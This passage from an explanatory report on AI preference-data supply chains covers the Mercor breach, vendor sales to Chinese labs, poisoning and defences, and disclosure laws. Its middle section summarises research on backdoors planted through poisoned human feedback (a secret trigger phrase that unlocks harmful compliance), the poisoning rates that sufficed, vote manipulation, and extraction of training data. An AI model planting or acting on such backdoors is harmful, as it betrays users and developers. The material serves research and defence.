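There is no public evidence that Meta read its competitors' data. But a client can't easily verify that a part-owner hasn't read its data, and a competitor who saw only the guidelines would learn which weaknesses a developer was trying to fix. Clients that moved to another vendor avoided Meta's part-ownership but still shared a supplier with competitors. By early 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all reportedly clients of Mercor.

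### The Mercor breach

The attack that reached Mercor began when a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, another company's security scanner. Through Trivy, the group obtained the login of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect applications to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says that on 27 March the group used this login to publish two versions of LiteLLM containing code that stole passwords and access keys. The versions stayed online for about 40 minutes.

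On 30 March another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. A woman in Hawaii filed a class action against Mercor on 1 April. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported that Mercor had confirmed the LiteLLM attack had affected it. WIRED then reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely.

| Statement | Status in early April 2026 |
|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor, along with thousands of other companies | Confirmed by Mercor |
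| Mercor acted promptly to contain the incident and brought in outside investigators | Mercor's own account |
| Hackers took about four terabytes, including source code and a user database | Claimed by Lapsus$, not validated by Mercor |
| The hackers had Mercor's Slack messages and videos of its contractors | Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to show this |
| The breach put more than 40,000 people at risk of identity theft | Alleged in the class action |
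| Clients' datasets or training methods leaked | Unconfirmed; OpenAI was investigating |
| Meta paused its work with Mercor | Reported by WIRED; Meta made no public comment |

The Next Web writes that Mercor itself found four terabytes of data exposed, but two days later TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) says that the company had not validated the claim. Mercor also didn't answer Nolan's questions about Lapsus$. The hackers' claim is therefore best treated as unverified, especially as they were trying to sell the data.

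Even if the four-terabyte total is right, it gives little indication of how many labels leaked. According to The Next Web, about three terabytes were recorded interviews and identity documents, and another 939 gigabytes were source code. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that outsiders don't know how much annotated data was in the collection. The alleged price was $1 million for a non-exclusive copy, less than Mercor paid its contractors in a day. Whether that would be a good price depends on how much of the data was expert work rather than interview videos.

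For the contractors, the serious loss is the interviews and documents, because they can't easily get new Social Security numbers. The clients were more worried about their methods, such as how they select data and instruct annotators, although a developer can rewrite its guidelines. Several clients depended on the same vendor, so one intrusion could expose them all. Stricter separation between clients' data might have limited the damage, but the public accounts don't describe how Mercor had arranged its storage.

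None of these accounts suggests that the hackers changed any labels. But a stolen key sometimes lets its holder change a database as well as read it, so a client would want to check. A client with signed copies of the labels from before the attack could do so in minutes.

The breach apparently drove away one large client but did little to slow Mercor's growth. Meta had not resumed work with Mercor by 22 July, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly made 4.16 billion yuan in half a year, more than in all of last year"). OpenAI had not stopped its projects in April, and Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July. Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier.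 It later raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

### Sales to Chinese developers

Mercor's clients did not consent to sharing data with Lapsus$. Vendors also choose to sell to their clients' competitors, which became a political issue in the United States in 2026 because some of the buyers were Chinese.

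Forbes reported on 5 August that China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, two entrepreneurs gave Forbes this figure after hearing it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Those executives presumably knew their own companies' spending much better than the other developers'.

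The published details probably account for only about a sixth of the estimated $500 million. *The $500M Side Door*, a Roko's Basilisk newsletter summarising the Forbes report, says that Chinese developers supplied about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter and at least $50 million of recurring revenue at AfterQuery, a smaller vendor. Based on Mercor's total revenue for the half-year, its 2% is probably about $7 million a quarter, or under $30 million a year. Either other vendors sell far more to Chinese developers or the $500 million estimate is too high.

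When first asked about the sales, Mercor declined to comment, and AfterQuery and Surge AI said they don't disclose their customers. None of the three vendors denied the sales, which were legal.

In November the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine companies, including Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Invisible, in connection with work for Chinese developers. EconoTimes notes that the evidence and the kind of work varied by company. ChinaTalk's most specific finding was that Mercor had sold Alibaba reinforcement-learning environments for software engineering. These environments are simulated workplaces that give a model tasks and score the results. People often design the tasks and write the standards for success, so an environment can contain a lot of human judgment even if it includes no preference comparisons.

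Mercor reports that such training, using 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists, raised the first-attempt success rate of a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open model, from 16% to 27% on 480 separate tasks. This shows that the product can be valuable, but it isn't evidence of a sale, because anyone can download Qwen and train it.

Mercor's chief executive has since confirmed that the company has Chinese clients. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* ("AI-market billionaires fall out over Mercor") reported on 4 December that he put their share at less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He was responding to criticism from the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, rivals that would benefit if Mercor lost clients. The new figure is below the 2% that Forbes reported, perhaps because it covers a different period. The share may grow. The Information's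 *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win more Chinese developers as clients.

A vendor that sells to competing developers may make a custom dataset for one of them and a standard dataset for anyone who will pay. The public reports don't establish that any vendor gave one client's confidential records to another. But a vendor can still use what it learned on a custom project in later work. If OpenAI paid a vendor to spend months debating how to grade a legal memo, the vendor's next legal rubric would probably be better, whoever bought it.

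Developers can pay to keep a dataset to themselves. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that exclusive environments cost four to five times as much as shared ones. This premium reflects both the value buyers place on secrecy and the vendor's incentive to sell the same work repeatedly.

### Should the United States restrict these sales?

Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants the US government to stop giving contracts to vendors that help companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. This would put some pressure on vendors, since Surge AI has listed the US Army and Air Force as customers and Mercor told its staff in July that it had won a federal contract. But a vendor that earns more from China than from the US government could give up the government work. King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, reports that none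 of the four vendors named in the story replied to requests for comment.

US rules already prohibit or restrict bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, but they exclude data that doesn't relate to an individual, so they don't cover most rubrics and environments. Dagher proposes extending the rules to custom training data and banning its sale to a list of Chinese developers. Vendors would have to establish who owns every other customer and what that customer will train. Public datasets would stay exempt.

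One objection is that files are easy to copy. Dagher answers that vendors are easier to police than a company selling to millions, because they have only a handful of large customers, and that whistleblowers among their many contractors could claim rewards. The argument about customers is fairly convincing for direct sales, but the one about whistleblowers is weaker, because annotators like Katya who don't know the buyer would have nothing to report.

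Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that restrictions would damage open-source AI in the United States. He thinks that if vendors lost their Chinese income, only the two or three richest developers could afford to build their own networks of experts. His argument depends on how much of the vendors' income comes from China. Mercor would survive losing 1% or 2% of its revenue, but a smaller vendor such as AfterQuery might find it harder to do without Chinese income.

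It is also unclear how much the purchases help. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes environments from Surge AI contributed greatly to models from the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, but nobody has published a comparison with versions trained without those environments. DeepSeek says it needs very few human annotations for tasks that are hard to check.

Companies have rarely limited sales voluntarily. Scale AI withdrew from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, but its competitors kept selling. China's commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of their important training data abroad.

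### Unequal access to Arena's votes

Data contributed by the public can also be shared unequally. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, vote for free, and the site has released some of their votes for anyone to use. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data the site generated and Google 19.2%, while the 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined.

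Much of the difference came from how often the site showed each model. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt visitors send to that model, so it collects more data when the model appears more often. Developers could also test unreleased versions privately, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

The researchers trained a small model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data to test whether the data was useful. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard with no Arena data and 49.9% when the share was 70%. Another model judged those comparisons, so the result doesn't show that people would have noticed a similar improvement. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the site, and Arena's operators disputed several of the paper's claims. Regardless of the exact percentages, a developer that sees more of the site's prompts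 has an advantage because it can train for the questions visitors tend to ask.

### How many false labels does it take?

Poisoning means deliberately inserting false labels to change how a trained model behaves. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but an attacker can choose false labels that all bias the model in the same direction.

Rando and Tramèr tried to use poisoned feedback to train a model that behaved normally until a prompt contained a secret phrase, and then complied with harmful requests (*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, 2023). Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make a model mention a chosen name in a favourable or unfavourable light (*Best-of-Venom*, 2024). Pathmanathan and colleagues examined the poisoning of direct preference optimisation (*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, 2024), and Junlin Wu and colleagues studied attacks on reward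 models (*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, 2024).

| Experiment | Share of comparisons poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | 0.5% | Accuracy at recognising harmful answers fell from 75% to 44% when the phrase was present |
| Rando and Tramèr, chatbot after RLHF | About 5% | The hidden behaviour survived training |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1% to 5% | The model produced the chosen name with the intended sentiment much more often |
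| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 0.5% | Direct preference optimisation produced harmful behaviour |
| Junlin Wu and colleagues | 0.3% | The attack always succeeded, in the most extreme case |

The gap between 0.5% and 5% in the first two rows suggests that reinforcement learning gives some protection. A reward model can pick up a false preference from few examples, but the behaviour then has to appear in the answers the chatbot generates during training. Direct preference optimisation skips this step, which may be why 0.5% was enough.

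*PoisonBench* (2024) tested about 20 models and found that larger ones weren't reliably more resistant to poisoned data. Measuring the poisoned data as a percentage of the total may understate the danger for large datasets. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes, although some had trained on far more clean text. They poisoned the text that models first learn from, so the result is only indirect evidence about preference data.

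In these experiments, researchers could choose which records to alter, and they mostly used public datasets and fairly small models. A commercial developer mixes data from many sources and discards some of it, so an outsider would find it harder to predict which false labels will reach training.

User votes are the easiest feedback data to try to manipulate. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel and colleagues showed that one user's upvotes and downvotes could train a small open model to give all users false facts and write insecure code. They ran the training themselves and didn't test a commercial chatbot. Using records of roughly 1.7 million votes, Min and colleagues calculated in 2025 that a few hundred dishonest votes could improve a model's position in Arena's rankings.

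Real attempts of this kind predate chatbots. Elie Bursztein of Google wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting a great deal of spam as legitimate mail. The OpenAI contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers is an example of sabotage by an insider, though one person's occasional bad choices would probably have little effect.

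### How well do defences work?

Junlin Wu and colleagues tested several leading defences, designed for other kinds of data poisoning, against poisoned preference comparisons and found that they had limited effect at best. Poisoned comparisons are hard to filter out because they can look like ordinary differences in taste, and a developer that deletes everything unusual will also delete honest minority opinions.

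Limiting each person's influence is more promising. HelpSteer3 had more than 6,400 annotators, so if they all did equal amounts of work, about 19 people would produce 0.3% of the judgments. Recruiting 19 conspirators would probably be harder than controlling 19 accounts, and one man told AlgorithmWatch's investigators that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Identity checks therefore help protect the model from manipulation as well as preventing payment fraud.

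Collecting several votes per comparison also helps, but mainly on clear cases. If dishonest accounts cast 5% of the votes, spread at random, and three people judge each pair, dishonest accounts will hold a majority on only 0.7% of pairs. If honest annotators agree with each other 72% of the time, as in OpenAI's summarisation data, a single dishonest vote will decide another 3.8% of pairs because the two honest annotators disagree. These are the close pairs, where a wrong result usually does less harm.

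A developer can cap how much each user account's votes contribute, delay votes from new accounts and watch for sudden bursts. It can also compare users' votes with paid annotators' choices before training on them. All these checks require the developer to keep the account codes. With good provenance records, it can also remove everything a suspicious account submitted and retrain the model.

### Can a trained model reveal preference data?

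Someone with no access to the data files may still learn about them by querying the trained model. One method is extraction, which gets the model to reproduce text from its training data. Another is membership inference, which tests whether the training data included a particular record.

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), Pappu and colleagues found that a model was much less likely to memorise code used for the reward model and reinforcement learning than code it had learned to imitate directly. This is unsurprising because in RLHF the chatbot never trains on the comparisons themselves. But the model usually retained text it had already memorised from demonstrations. Identity preference optimisation, a relative of direct preference optimisation that trains on the chosen and rejected answers, made the model more likely to reproduce training data than RLHF did.

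Feng and colleagues found a similar difference for membership inference in *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024). They could identify training records more easily in models trained by direct preference optimisation than in models trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning. A developer that wants to train a model on sensitive chats therefore has a privacy reason to use a separate reward model and keep it private.

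The data leaked in these experiments is mainly the text of prompts and answers. The annotator's name is safe if the developer never put it in the training file. The woman in Lyon and her brother are more exposed, because their words are part of the prompt.

Extracted training data can also have commercial value. Barbero and colleagues reported in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) that models with downloadable weights readily reproduced data from the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. Many outputs kept the meaning of the training data but changed the wording slightly, so counting only near-exact copies missed most of the reproduced data. A new model trained on the extracted data recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance. A developer that pays extra for exclusive data and then publishes the model's weights may therefore be giving some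 of that data to its competitors.

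## Laws, standards and public disclosure

Outsiders can learn what guidelines a chatbot's annotators followed and how often they agreed only if the developer publishes this information or a regulator asks for it. Querying the chatbot may recover some of the text it learned from, but not these details. The EU, China and California all have rules on training data, but none of the rules described below requires a developer to publish an agreement rate for its preference comparisons.

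| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires about labels | Who can check | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Suitable practices for annotation and labelling, and as few errors as possible | National authorities, with access to the data | No; from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Documentation of the training data, and a public summary of its sources | The EU's AI Office; anyone can read the summary | Yes, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
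| China's generative AI measures | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Clear annotation rules, sample checks and training for annotators | Chinese regulators | Yes, since August 2023 |
| China's GB/T 45674-2025 | Nobody directly, because it is a recommended standard | Safety requirements for annotation work | Regulators and assessors who choose to apply it | Yes, since November 2025 |
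| California's AB 2013 | Developers offering generative AI to Californians | A public statement of the types of labels used | Anyone can read the statement, but the law gives nobody access to the data | Yes, since January 2026 |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's most detailed rules on labels are in Article 10, which covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or marks exams. A provider, meaning the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, must manage its data, including annotation and labelling, in a way that suits the system's purpose. The provider must also state what the data is supposed to measure, look for biases and gaps, and make the data as free of errors as possible. An annex requires the technical documentation to describe the labelling procedures.

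These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Article 10 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by their own EU safety rules. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool trained on carelessly labelled data in November 2027 and keep selling it as long as its design did not change significantly. The proposed changes to the GDPR are a separate part of the Omnibus package, and the EU is still negotiating them.

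Article 10 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention preference comparisons. Those used to train a high-risk system presumably count as training data, but "free of errors" is hard to define when careful people can prefer different answers. Providers will probably have to show that they followed a sensible process, since they can't show that every label is right.

Most providers of stand-alone systems will assess their own compliance. National authorities can demand the documentation and full access to the training data, which is more than any of the other rules here clearly allows. However, a company that sells a recruitment tool often builds it on another developer's chatbot. The company can document its own labels, but it may know nothing about the preference data used to train the chatbot, and it is unclear how far Article 10 applies to that data.

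### General-purpose models in the EU

The chatbot's developer has different duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. The documentation must cover where the training data came from, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how many data points it contains. The law's list includes cleaning and filtering but not annotators, their guidelines or how often they agree.

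A voluntary code of practice fills part of this gap. On its documentation form, developers describe the methods and resources they used to annotate data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the whole code, while Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not. The completed form goes to the regulator, and the code only encourages companies to consider publishing it.

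The public gets a summary of the training content, written to an official template that groups data by source: public datasets, data from third parties, scraped websites, users' data, synthetic data and anything else. Preference comparisons bought from a vendor have no heading of their own. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 does list preference data, but without a quantity.

The AI Office has been able to penalise providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, and the amending law widened its enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It can request further information needed to assess compliance. An official could therefore ask for a developer's agreement rate, but the developer would not be required to have calculated one.

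The Act also requires AI systems that generate text to mark it in a form that software can detect. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were on the market before August. If the marks survive copying, they could help vendors find demonstrations that annotators pasted from a chatbot. They won't show whether an annotator comparing two answers copied a chatbot's choice.

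### China's measures and standards

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* are the only law of the three that regulates how developers run annotation. Article 8 requires them to write clear, specific and practical annotation rules, assess the quality of the labels, check a sample for accuracy, and train and supervise annotators. Under Article 19, developers must tell regulators, on request, the source, size and type of their training data and their annotation rules, and provide any technical and data support the regulators need. The measures don't require developers to publish any of this, and they don't cover models kept for internal use or offered only abroad.

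The measures set no minimum for accuracy or agreement and don't single out preference comparisons. A company could comply by checking 50 labels out of a million, unless a regulator objected.

TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, was more specific. It barred the same person from being both annotator and reviewer on one task. Reviewers had to approve every safety label, but for other labels a manual check of part of each batch was enough. The document also told companies to give annotators enough time for each task, which the EU and Californian rules don't address. Time pressure was a problem for Katya and her colleagues at Mercor, who raced to finish tasks announced half an hour earlier.

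The national standard on annotation, GB/T 45674-2025, followed in April 2025. The "T" in its name marks it as recommended, so companies can legally ignore it. But a companion standard, GB/T 45654, supports the registration and testing of services that can influence public opinion. According to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that standard refers readers to GB/T 45674 for annotation. A company that has to register its chatbot therefore has good reason to follow both.

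The introduction to CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of the draft, notes that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Suppose annotators must mark any answer that criticises the Party as unsafe, and reviewers find that they did so 99% of the time. The labels are accurate under the rule, so an inspector checking compliance would report no fault, but a reward model trained on them will score a true criticism of the Party below an evasive answer.

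CSET had not found a public copy of the final text when it published its translation. *GB/T 45674-2025* (2025), a sales page for the standard, offers an English translation for $459. Chinese companies can also use CECC's *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025) ("Compliance guide for AI data annotation"), an industry guide that covers annotation from collecting the data to deleting it. The guide is also meant for buyers checking a delivery and outside firms assessing a vendor, so a contract could draw on it for some of the detail that the law lacks.

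### California's AB 2013

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers to post information about their training data on their websites. It covers generative AI released since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians, free or paid. Under the definitions reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), training includes fine-tuning, so the requirement covers preference data.

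The law asks for a "high-level summary" of the datasets, and section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists what it must contain. Several of the items are useful for human feedback data:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- the number of data points, which may be a general range;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data;
- whether it contains personal information;
- how the developer cleaned or changed it, and why;
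- when the developer collected it, and whether it used synthetic data.

For labelled datasets, the developer must also describe "the types of labels used". A developer could apparently satisfy this by stating that its data includes chosen and rejected answers. It doesn't have to mention who made the choices, what guidelines they were given or how often annotators agreed. It is less clear whether the developer has to name its data vendors. A vendor is a source of the data, but a developer could argue that "data-labelling companies" is enough for a high-level summary.

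Section 3111 sets no penalty and doesn't say who enforces it. California's attorney general could probably act under the state's general law on unfair business practices, but readers can't check a disclosure against the data. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues from the layout and style of Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote it, and that AI companies aren't taking the law seriously. The style is weak evidence about the contents, since either a chatbot or a lawyer could write an accurate statement or an empty one. Vague answers would be better evidence that companies aren't taking the law seriously.

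### What an ISO certificate would show

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of international standards on the quality of data for machine learning. Companies adopt it voluntarily, or because a customer asks them to. Three of its parts matter most for labels:

- Part 2 defines measures of data quality, including whether labels are complete, consistent and balanced.
- Part 3 sets requirements for managing quality: an organisation has to decide what quality it needs, assign responsibility, measure the results and correct problems.
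- Part 4 gives guidance on the process itself, including how to organise the labelling of training data.

A vendor following the series would write a specification for each labelling project, choose measures and targets, check the labels against them and record how it handled failures. Many of the better practices described earlier, such as numbered guidelines and calibration batches, would fit easily into this system.

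ISO doesn't certify anyone, so an independent certification body would normally audit a vendor. It would audit against Part 3 because that part contains requirements. The auditors would interview staff and inspect a sample of records. Their certificate would show that the vendor had a working system for managing quality when they visited. The certificate has some value to a buyer, since a vendor with no record of who reviewed a batch would probably fail the audit.

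An ISO certificate wouldn't show that the labels are good. The organisation sets its own targets within the standard's limits, so a vendor that meets its target kappa of 0.3 may pass, while one that scores 0.6 against a target of 0.7 and ignores the shortfall may fail. A preference dataset can also do well on completeness, consistency and balance even if most of its annotators prefer confidently worded wrong answers. In the EU, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements the standard covers, but only if the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. An ISO certificate alone doesn't create that presumption.

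### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford University, gives AI companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about their main model. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies, which averaged 41 points and earned only 31% of the points for disclosing how they acquire data. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the fall exaggerates the change because 55 of the 100 questions were new and several others were stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report, which doesn't depend on the questions, fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

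Three of the questions cover data that people made for the model: its main sources, the instructions the developer gave, and the workers' pay, location and protections. OpenAI disclosed nothing on any of the three for its o3 model, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

Anthropic also scored zero on all three, but Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that it disclosed somewhat more. It said it used its own teams and several outside vendors, whose names it withheld to protect its competitive position and intellectual property. It had published wellbeing standards for vendors' workers, but not their pay. Its earlier research included instructions for annotators, but these earned no point because outsiders couldn't tell whether it still used them.

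A high score doesn't necessarily mean a company treats its annotators well or collects good labels. IBM, which scored 95 overall, got the point for instructions by telling Stanford CRFM that it had acquired no new human-made data. A company can also earn the point for workers' conditions by stating that it doesn't know them. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer's answer lists public, licensed and machine-generated data, but the scorers' summary adds data that people made or annotated. The two are hard to reconcile.

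None of the index's 100 questions is about how often annotators agreed or how many labels were wrong. The index does publish an agreement rate for its own scoring, in which two team members scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4% of them before discussing the rest.

Documents from 2026 show little change in what AI developers disclose. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 named data-labelling services and paid contractors among its data sources. It listed the same three tasks for workers as the September 2026 card described earlier. DeepSeek's V4 report doesn't say how many human annotations the company used.

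Nvidia discloses more about its preference data. Its December 2025 report on Nemotron 3 Nano lists HelpSteer3 as a source, and the HelpSteer3 paper gives the number of annotators, names the two vendors and includes parts of the annotation guidelines. Nvidia has no score in the index because it declined to take part.

### The argument for disclosing more

Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for disclosure in 2023, in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argued that RLHF can fail at each stage, from the choice of annotators to the final model, and that outsiders can't judge these risks without knowing how the developer carried out each stage. For human feedback, they asked developers to disclose:

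- how they selected and trained annotators;
- how they chose the examples for annotators to judge;
- what kind of feedback they collected, such as comparisons or ratings;
- how they checked its quality and measured its consistency.

The proposal also asks for details of how the reward model handles disagreement and how well it performs. The details could go to the public, to auditors or to both.

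The evidence since then mostly supports them. Outsiders could find the problems in Anthropic's harmlessness data and HelpSteer2, described earlier, only because Anthropic had released its comparisons and Zhang and colleagues had obtained the individual judgments behind HelpSteer2. They cannot run similar checks on the data behind the leading commercial chatbots.

Developers most often reply that the details are trade secrets. xAI sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013, partly on this ground. The argument is fairly strong for rubrics and the choice of prompts, because a competitor could copy them or work out which weaknesses a developer was trying to fix. It is much weaker for an agreement rate or the number of annotators, which would give a competitor little to copy.

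Wan and colleagues point out that companies in the same market disclose very different amounts, and conclude that disclosure is largely a choice. IBM, their best example, had no new human-made data to describe, so its score doesn't show how much disclosure would hurt a company with thousands of annotators. Nvidia is a better example, but it earns most of its money from chips, and it benefits when other companies train models on its data.

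When Anthropic declined to name its licensed data sources, it also said that disclosure "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". That is true of a list of suppliers, but it is harder to argue for error rates, because a developer required to publish them must first measure them.

Some details would also help attackers. Someone planning to submit false labels could use information about how often a vendor checks identities and what proportion of items are gold. People who post abuse could use detailed moderation guidelines to stay just inside the rules. Wan and colleagues answer a similar worry about model theft by noting that 8 of the 13 companies describe their protections in general terms with little or no loss of security. The same approach should work for labels. A developer can publish how many accounts it removed for fraud without explaining how it caught them.

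Manipulation by the developers themselves is a more serious problem. If customers start comparing agreement rates, developers could most easily raise theirs by deleting disputed comparisons. Nvidia published the agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference both before and after filtering, but a less candid company could publish only the second figure. A developer could also choose easier pairs, which would raise agreement but make the data less useful for training the reward model. A published rate is therefore useful only with a description of the pairs and the number the developer removed.

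Giving the information only to regulators would avoid much of the commercial and security risk. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure, and argues that this can't create public trust by itself. The report is about the effects of models after release, but the point applies to labels too. Regulators have few annotation specialists, whereas dozens of researchers have found faults in public preference datasets without being asked.

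Customers may be able to get companies to disclose more than either group can. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher in the index, and Wan and colleagues suggest this is because business customers take on some of the model's risks and want assurances. A bank buying a chatbot could ask for unfiltered agreement rates in the contract.

### Auditing one dataset under each set of rules

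In an invented example, a developer makes five claims about its preference data:

1. Two annotators judged each of 100,000 pairs of answers.
2. They made every choice without help from AI.
3. They followed version 3.2 of the guidelines.
4. They agreed on 85% of the pairs.
5. Where facts can settle the matter, the chosen answer was correct 95% of the time.

None of these rules gives independent researchers the right to see the data. The auditor in the table works for a regulator or, under ISO, for a certification body that the developer pays. The high-risk column assumes that the model sorts job applicants and that Article 10 already applies to its data.

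| Claim | EU, high-risk system | EU, general-purpose model | China | California, reading the public statement | ISO/IEC 5259 certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 pairs | Can count them | Can check the documentation | Can ask for the size and supporting data | Sees a range at most | Can check sampled records |
| No help from AI | Can look for signs of copying | Can ask what controls existed | Can ask what controls existed | Learns only whether the developer used synthetic data | Can check that controls exist |
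| Guidelines 3.2 | Can read them and compare labels | Can ask how annotation worked | Can demand the annotation rules | No | Can read them and check sampled work |
| 85% agreement | Can recalculate it if the individual choices survive | Only by requesting more information | Possibly, by requesting data | No | Can check the method and perhaps the result |
| 95% correct | Can fact-check a sample | Only by requesting more information | Possibly, by requesting data | No | Not normally |

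Suppose an auditor with full access checks the agreement rate first and finds from the individual choices that the annotators agreed on 72,000 of the 100,000 pairs, or 72%. The developer had claimed 85% because it dropped 15,300 of the 28,000 disputed pairs before calculating the rate, which left 72,000 agreements among 84,700 pairs. Dropping those pairs may have been reasonable, but the 85% claim was misleading. The auditor couldn't have discovered this if the developer had kept only the final labels, and neither Article 10 nor AB 2013 expressly requires a developer to keep each annotator's choice.

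To test the claim about correct answers, the auditor draws 200 pairs at random from those that can be settled by checking facts and gives them to fact-checkers, who find that the chosen answer was wrong in 24. That is an error rate of 12%, plus or minus about 4.5 percentage points, so the developer's figure of 5% is very unlikely to be right. This check is the most informative of the five. It might take a few days, and the auditor could do it without knowing anything about the annotators.

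Complying with any of these sets of rules would not prove that no annotator used AI, and none of them requires a developer to supervise a sample of annotators to estimate how much copying happens.
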